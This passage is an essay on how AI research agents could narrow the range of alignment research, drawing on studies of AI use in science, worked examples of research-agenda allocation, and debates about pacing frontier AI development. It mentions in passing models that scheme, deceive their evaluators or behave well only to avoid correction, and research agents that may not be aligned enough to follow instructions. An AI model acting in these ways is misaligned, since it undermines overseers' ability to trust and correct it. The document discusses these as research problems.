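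Agents also seem weak at the reframing that such work needs. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, agents received five papers and had to propose something new. Their ideas were closer to those papers than later human papers citing the same work were, with distance scores of 0.322 and 0.410 respectively. GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models without public weights, stayed closest at 0.289. The gap appeared in all 12 fields, including mathematics.

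Mathematics was the only field where the agents' ideas were no more clustered than those in the human papers. Software can also check a formal proof with almost no effort. Agents could therefore help theorists quickly prove or refute a precisely stated conjecture, so the small gain in the comparison applies mainly to finding the right concepts.

The agenda that agents speed up most isn't always the best use of them, because it may need more work to reach the same goal. Suppose researchers could stop models from scheming either by making them robust against every hostile input, which takes 1,000 person-years, or by finding and protecting the parts of a model that hold its goals, which takes 100. If agents make the robustness work ten times as fast and the targeted work only twice as fast, the targeted work is still the better choice, because it takes 50 person-years and the robustness work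 takes 100.

### Why more projects can cover a narrower range

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, with 25 on each of the four agendas, and each researcher finishes one project a year. Agents then raise output per person tenfold for post-training fixes, fivefold for interpretability, twofold for scalable oversight and 1.2-fold for agent foundations. The last column gives the number of equally active agendas that would have the same entropy as the mix.

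| | Post-training fixes | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations | Total projects | Effective number of agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 4.0 |
| With agents, nobody moves | 250 | 125 | 50 | 30 | 455 | 3.0 |
| With agents, half the staff of the two slowest agendas move to post-training fixes | 500 | 125 | 25 | 15 | 665 | 2.1 |

If researchers stay on their current agendas, every agenda completes more projects than before. The agendas that AI agents speed up least become a smaller share of the total, and readers may give them less attention. If researchers move to the agendas that complete the most projects, the laboratory finishes almost seven times as many projects overall, but agent foundations drops from 25 projects to 15 and scalable oversight gets no benefit from the agents.

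Researchers and managers both have reason to move to agendas that AI labor speeds up, because researchers publish more there and managers can show more results for the same salaries. Laboratories will also control much of the AI labor, and they are likely to use it on problems whose value their own staff can easily see. Researchers call such problems legible to the laboratory. Legibility already influences which problems people work on, and it will matter most at companies that care least about alignment.

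Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to act under uncertainty that ordinary probabilities can't describe, is an extreme example. Even if it were the best route to alignment, a company probably wouldn't give it all of its agents. People who favour such an agenda may do better to look for a related problem that a company would see as useful. Companies do support work on some hard problems, though. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind safety teams for amplified oversight (a form of scalable oversight), interpretability and automated alignment research.

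Better agents might reverse the pull towards familiar problems. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things already known. In these models, moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas cheaper, so scientists choose more of it. They turn to more novel questions only when AI is capable enough. If Gans is right, the pull towards familiar problems would be strongest during partial automation.

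### Evidence from the sciences

Hao, Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether AI narrows research, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to find papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, from 1980 to 2025. On an expert-labelled sample, the classifier had an F1-score, which combines missed papers and false alarms, of 0.875 out of 1.

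To measure range, they turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and calculated each batch's knowledge extent:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the centre of the batch. The extent is therefore the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median extent for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

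Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so there was less of the back-and-forth typical of a new field.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use across topics was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relationship with funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact. Plentiful data played a similar role to scores in the example laboratory. Scientists who used AI produced about three times as many papers, and those papers were concentrated where the tools worked best.

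The study is weaker evidence that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the sample, and Hao and colleagues compared them with other papers. Adding papers to a field can't shrink its total range. The range shrinks only if people leave other topics, as in the last row of the laboratory example, and comparing two groups of papers can't show whether they did. The extent measure also depends on a single distant paper in each batch, though AI papers also had lower entropy, a measure that doesn't have this weakness.

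Hao and colleagues' result may not carry over to alignment either. They left out computer science and mathematics, and the AI methods they found most often were older tools, such as support vector machines (which sort data into classes) and neural networks for images, not research agents. They also say they can't fully establish cause. Scientists may simply use AI where the problem suits it.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found the same pattern with a different measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers using AI than among the rest. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no method, so the pattern doesn't seem to result from using just any method.

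Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, asked instead whether whole fields had changed. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured diversity by how much the terms in random pairs of papers differed. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after language models appeared in late 2022. It seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, but the fall shrank substantially when they removed 105 standard phrases about licensing and author roles.

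Both findings can be true, because AI papers can be similar to one another while the field as a whole stays as wide as before, particularly if they are a small part of it. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure may also miss modest changes, since two random papers share so little vocabulary that almost every pair scores close to 1. Their data end in 2025, when agents still did much less research than they do now.

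Diversity in computer science, the field closest to alignment, declined almost linearly from 2015. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to researchers concentrating on deep learning and later generative AI. The decline started well before language models and slowed slightly after 2021. So a field can narrow towards a popular method without AI agents, and alignment could too.

Training might widen the range of ideas agents propose. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to suggest more original ideas. The model's coverage of seven types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to using about 1.4 more types. Nobody has shown that the wider range contains more ideas that work.

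### Failures without a benchmark

Agents that improve a score can work only on failures that someone has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Such a failure could become dangerous in a more capable model, and agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against".

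In the August study, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A score above 0.9 left too little to improve, and a score near zero might mean the model lacked the ability the test required. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude failures that are rare in small models and tests that small models can't follow.

Rare failures are also hard to measure with tests of the usual size. The benchmarks had about 200 examples on average, and a test that size has only an 18% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Cheap labor could help by having agents run far more conversations, but someone first has to suspect the failure and describe it.

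### Making more agendas scorable

Researchers can reply that the narrowing depends on which measures exist, and that they can build more. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda for its grant programme, the UK AI Security Institute asks for tests that turn conceptual problems in alignment into measurable tasks. The institute wants tests of scalable oversight in areas where people lack the expertise, time or money to judge an answer, and tests against models that might try to deceive their evaluators.

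One method for building such tests is sandwiching, in which people without expertise supervise a model on a problem and experts who know the answer then grade the result. The grade measures the oversight by how close the non-experts came to the experts. Sandwiching works only where experts exist, so it can't directly test oversight of a model that knows more than anyone. AISI thinks automation may work for some parts of alignment and meet obstacles in others, and it wants research that increases the number of parts that can be automated.

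The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, has gone further and turned part of its agenda into a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate what a neural network does without running it many times. Contestants receive a network with random weights and a fixed compute budget, and must predict the average activity of each hidden neuron over random inputs.

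AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* describes a contest to estimate a network's average output. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Its error falls with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the error takes four times the compute. Contestants can try to do better by calculating from the weights. The contest invites entries written with the help of language models and ranks them on a leaderboard. These conditions are close to those under which agents did well in Anthropic's studies.

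Random sampling is a poor way to find rare catastrophic behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, researchers would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for anything researchers can estimate by random sampling, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. If the principle is true, it could let interpretability researchers define success formally as matching or beating sampling with the same compute. It would be much harder to meet that standard with results that only look like progress.

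ARC's contest is the best example of how a theoretical agenda can become suitable for agents. Before anyone could compete, though, theorists had to find the principle and choose the quantity to estimate, which is the kind of conceptual work that agents speed up least. The contest also covers only an easier version of the problem. According to AIcrowd, the final goal is methods for trained networks, but these are "remarkably hard" to produce, so the contest starts with networks that have random weights. Agents might find excellent methods that work only because the weights are random. ARC could check this by testing whether the winning entries still beat sampling on small trained networks.

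## What people should work on before AI takes over more of the research

ARC's theorists had to do their conceptual work before agents could help them, and anyone planning alignment research now faces a similar question about what to do first. If agents will soon do most research labor for a few dollars an hour, some of the work people do today will be wasted, and some will determine what the agents do.

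### Unfinished agendas as instructions

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that expecting very capable AI within a few years is not a reason to drop research that would take decades, though people often treat it as one. Once AI can do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can only describe directions that somebody has already thought through to some extent. Even an agenda that is nowhere near practical use can go into a prompt. Without it, people would have to leave more of the choice to the AI system.

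Nesov therefore thinks partial progress is worth making on problems that people alone couldn't finish for decades, particularly in agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). Interpretability and control are more likely to be useful soon anyway. His argument supports opening many agendas now, because the first few months on a neglected problem add a direction that AI agents could pursue later, while another year on a well-known problem mostly adds detail to a direction they could already pursue.

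The 2026 experiments support part of this. Agents mostly stayed close to the literature they had read, so what people publish before agents take over will probably steer them a good deal. The same evidence supports an objection Charbel-Raphaël made in reply to Nesov, that agents who inherit a badly flawed agenda may entrench the mistake. He would rather leave them less but better guidance, perhaps on research methods or how to verify results.

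It isn't clear how much of an agenda people have to write down. In Anthropic's April study, a deliberately vague phrase was enough to keep agents on different paths, but those agents could measure their progress with a score. Without a score, an agent also needs to know what would count as progress. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, thought the most important things to hand over were a way to verify an approach and some information about whether it can work. Producing those takes much more work than writing a paragraph of instructions.

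Charbel-Raphaël also thinks short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He gives no calculation, but a few modest doubts can multiply to that figure. If there is a 50% chance that anyone assigns agents to the agenda, a 50% chance that the agents wouldn't have thought of it themselves, and a 40% chance that they finish in time, only a tenth of the original value is left. In the search model, an agenda worth 100 that costs 1 to test needs a 1% chance of success to be worth testing. If it is worth only 10, it needs a 10% chance, which is more than the 6% it needed before agents made tests cheap. For long-horizon agendas, a tenfold discount would more than cancel the gain from cheap labor.

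His other complaint is that researchers who have spent years on theory have a motive to like an argument that rescues it. They do have that motive, but it tells us little about whether the argument is right. David Manheim defended Nesov on different grounds, arguing that AI that roughly matches human researchers could arrive soon and superintelligence much later. Long-horizon work would then have more time than people assume when they plan only for their most likely scenario.

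Kajus, another commenter, pointed out that the plan depends on future AI research agents being aligned enough to do what people ask. If they aren't, a half-finished agenda is less useful, though probably not useless, because people who have worked on a problem can compare an agent's answer with their own work.

### Who will assign agents to an agenda

Nikola Jurkovic replied that agents will pursue a direction only if a lab's leaders choose it, or if the leaders defer to agents that do. Work on a long-term bet that the leaders don't respect will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should put a lot of effort into building credibility and explaining convincingly how their work would reduce risk. Credentials would also help them get hired in a period when agents can run experiments but can't manage research, and companies want experts to supervise the agents.

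John Wentworth entirely disagreed that researchers need to worry about persuading executives. He argued that no company stays ahead for long, so as long as one of the leading developers sells access to its models, anyone can use a near-frontier model on their own agenda. He thought researchers should learn to use AI researchers well instead.

Lucas Teixeira answered that companies control the compute and will use more of it on their own projects than they sell once AI research is automated. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would run short of compute. Thane Ruthenis argued that companies may stop selling their best models once those models could enable dangerous cyberattacks. If progress also accelerates, being 90 days behind the best model could mean a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

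So far outsiders such as Kirgis and colleagues have been able to do what Wentworth described. But Ruthenis's worry looks more realistic than it did in 2025, because Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify the kind of agenda. Jurkovic's advice fits agendas that need large training runs, but a theorist with an AI subscription and a clear problem can start without anyone's permission. The agendas Nesov most wants people to develop are mostly theoretical.

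### Three ways to spend a research year

Suppose a researcher has 1,800 hours to spend before agents take over more of the work. The researcher could start new agendas and take each to the point where an agent could continue it, deepen one existing agenda, or build measures that agents can use to check their progress. At the example laboratory, testing an agenda takes 600 hours of judgment, 200 of them spent on measures, so 1,800 hours would be enough to test three new agendas or build measures for nine existing ones.

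Each option can raise the chance of at least one success by about seven percentage points, but under different assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, with agendas' chances of success taken to be independent.

| Use of the year | What it produces | What gives a gain of about 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening new agendas | 3 agendas with a 5% chance each | Agents later take up half of them |
| Deepening one agenda | 1 agenda, further along | Its chance rises from 5% to 12% |
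| Building measures | Scores for 9 agendas | Agents with a score raise each chance from 5% to 6.3% |

Building measures looks like the easiest choice to justify if agents arrive soon and their judgment stays poor. Agents have done much better with a score than without one, so a gain of 1.3 points per agenda is a modest requirement. But 200 hours is enough to build a measure only where somebody already knows what to measure. For a conceptual agenda, one measure might take the whole year, and agents would then have to raise that agenda's chance of success to 12%, just as deepening it would have to.

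Developing measures for conceptual agendas may also be the work for which human time is scarcest. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) divides research into specified execution, open-ended technical work, formalization and strategic judgment, and expects AI to automate them in roughly that order. Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only to avoid correction) precisely enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. He reports that three of five agendas his team works on lack the right precise questions. He expects AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at formalization, with no larger speedup before late 2027. He admits that the quantitative evidence on formalization is thin, so the forecast is mostly his own judgment.

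Opening new agendas is the best use of people's time under a narrower set of assumptions. Agents have to be good enough to carry on an agenda without a score, or people would have to do the work themselves. They also have to be bad enough at choosing directions that they wouldn't have opened the agenda on their own. If their judgment quickly improves past that point, a seed is valuable only briefly. Kirgis's agents already had first ideas like the human authors' own, which counts somewhat against seeds in popular areas, but less against seeds in odd or unpopular ones, which agents are less likely to think of.

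If capable research agents are ten years away, deepening is better because people will have to finish the agenda themselves, and a year of detailed work will still be useful when they do. Deepening is also the only one of the three options that produces someone who knows one problem thoroughly, which matters if people will be judging agents' work on it.

If AI judgment soon exceeds that of human researchers in every respect, all three lose most of their value, and people would do best to work on whether they can trust the AI. A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that this holds for a researcher with a favourite problem, because work on monitoring, control and debate lets people use more powerful models at the same level of risk, which helps with everyone's problem. The post's author objected that nobody can measure that level of risk, so "the same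 risk" has no clear meaning. The commenter answered that it is enough for a safety team to be equally worried by two plans. This works for comparing plans, but the team could be wrong about the risk of both.

### Putting off work that agents will soon do cheaply

Jurkovic's third piece of advice was to delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering becomes cheap compared with other kinds of work. Suppose an engineering-heavy project and a conceptual one would each take one researcher twelve months today. Suppose also that a year from now, agents will cut the engineering-heavy project to three months, and AI help will cut the conceptual one to six, in line with Africa's guess. The researcher would finish both in 15 months by starting with the conceptual project, compared with 18 months by starting with the engineering-heavy one.

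Africa draws a similar conclusion for funders. He would fund open-ended technical work and formalization, build tools that offload execution, and stop paying for people whose main contribution is implementation. In March 2026 he predicted that AI would do nearly all specified execution in alignment within 6 to 12 months. That looks optimistic given OpenAI's October figures, which show its agents finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Some of those tasks are not precisely specified, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with his forecast. Still, a team that stopped writing code in March because of the forecast would have lost some useful months.

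People disagree about whether to delay research largely because they disagree about how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of research, and people and AI each contribute to the total. If agents will soon do 300 person-years of research a year, a person's year of work now saves them a little over a day, so the person might as well wait.

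In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the agents, so their understanding multiplies the agents' useful output. If a year of study makes people 20% better at directing the same agents, it adds 60 person-years of useful research every year. One commenter on the post reports that language models help only with questions the user can almost answer already, because the user can then spot a wrong answer quickly. The commenter also suggests that the multiplier may be negative for some people, so that more AI output leaves them further from the truth.

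The multiplicative model is probably closer to how research works during partial automation, when agents are slowed mostly by waiting for people. It stops applying once agents need little direction. The benefit of postponing work also depends on whether people would have learned something by doing it first. In the two-project example, starting with the conceptual project saves three months. That saving disappears if the researcher needed the experiments to understand the problem and the conceptual work takes three months longer without them.

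*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on an earlier paper by the same author, describes what happens if people lose that understanding. It warns that handing research to near-human AI may seem fine at first and make people complacent, when they are already poor at catching errors in model output. The author had proposed giving safety researchers faulty results without telling them, to see whether they would notice. If they missed simple flaws, they would probably miss subtle ones too. The author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, so it remains untested.

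Some work also takes calendar time however cheap labor becomes. Long serial research is one example, hence the argument that it can't start late. avturchin, a commenter on Nesov's post, gave another example from ageing research, where much of the work is collecting data on slow processes. The more years of data people gather now, the more data AI will have to use later. Alignment researchers could similarly record which agendas they expect to succeed, then wait to see what happens, building a set of judgments with known outcomes. Agents can't produce that record afterwards, and developers would need something like it to train or test a model's research taste.

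Jurkovic himself noted another drawback of putting off engineering. Working code and experimental results are especially good at convincing a laboratory that an agenda is serious. A theorist who puts off all engineering may have a better theory when AI agents arrive, but find nobody willing to lend them the agents.

### What an extra year or two would change

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), called for companies to slow down. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone in a sustained way, and compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models,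 by contrast, are worth studying. His case is strongest for empirical agendas, since a theorist working on what goals are could have used the extra years just as well in 2023.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing as the co-founder's intended uses for the time gained by pacing AI development. How much this time would help depends on which input is short. The example laboratory has enough judgment to test 15 agendas a year, which gives it a 54% chance of at least one success. A second year would raise that chance to 79% and a third to 90%, provided the new agendas don't all rest on the assumptions of the old ones.

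Extra time from a slowdown would probably matter most for training people. Suppose a senior researcher spends 300 hours a year teaching a junior one, who after two years can supply 600 hours of good judgment a year. If human judgment stops being scarce after two years, the laboratory has lost 600 hours. With one more year it breaks even, and with two more it gains 600. By this arithmetic, a laboratory that expects no slowdown would be right to stop training juniors, but it would then be badly placed if a slowdown happened.

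A delay of a year or two helps much less if alignment needs many years of serial research. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether it needs 10 to 30 years of research that nobody can do in parallel. At human speed, two extra years would cover between a fifteenth and a fifth of that. If agents can do serial conceptual work and think five times as fast as people, two years with them might count as ten, so for this kind of work a delay just before the dangerous stage would be worth more than a delay now.

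The steps companies have taken so far gain much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still rejects stopping AI development but proposes legal limits on its speed. One would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

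*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effects of these steps. In the group's model, the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The pre-training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this figure is somewhat low. The estimates have wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, the 14-day wait gives the example laboratory about 350 more hours of judgment, a little over half of what one agenda needs. Lifland also disputes Amodei's premise, because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

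The waiting period could also help alignment. It restricts the use of a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, so alignment researchers could presumably use that model from the first day. Fourteen days is enough for seven consecutive runs of the length Anthropic used in August. Researchers could start the runs immediately if they had benchmarks ready. Otherwise they would spend much of the two weeks building them, which is another reason to build benchmarks early.

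Moving staff to safety work may matter more than changing release dates. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of the first group came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. They are strong engineers, but agents are making engineering cheaper, and they will need time to learn which alignment results to believe.
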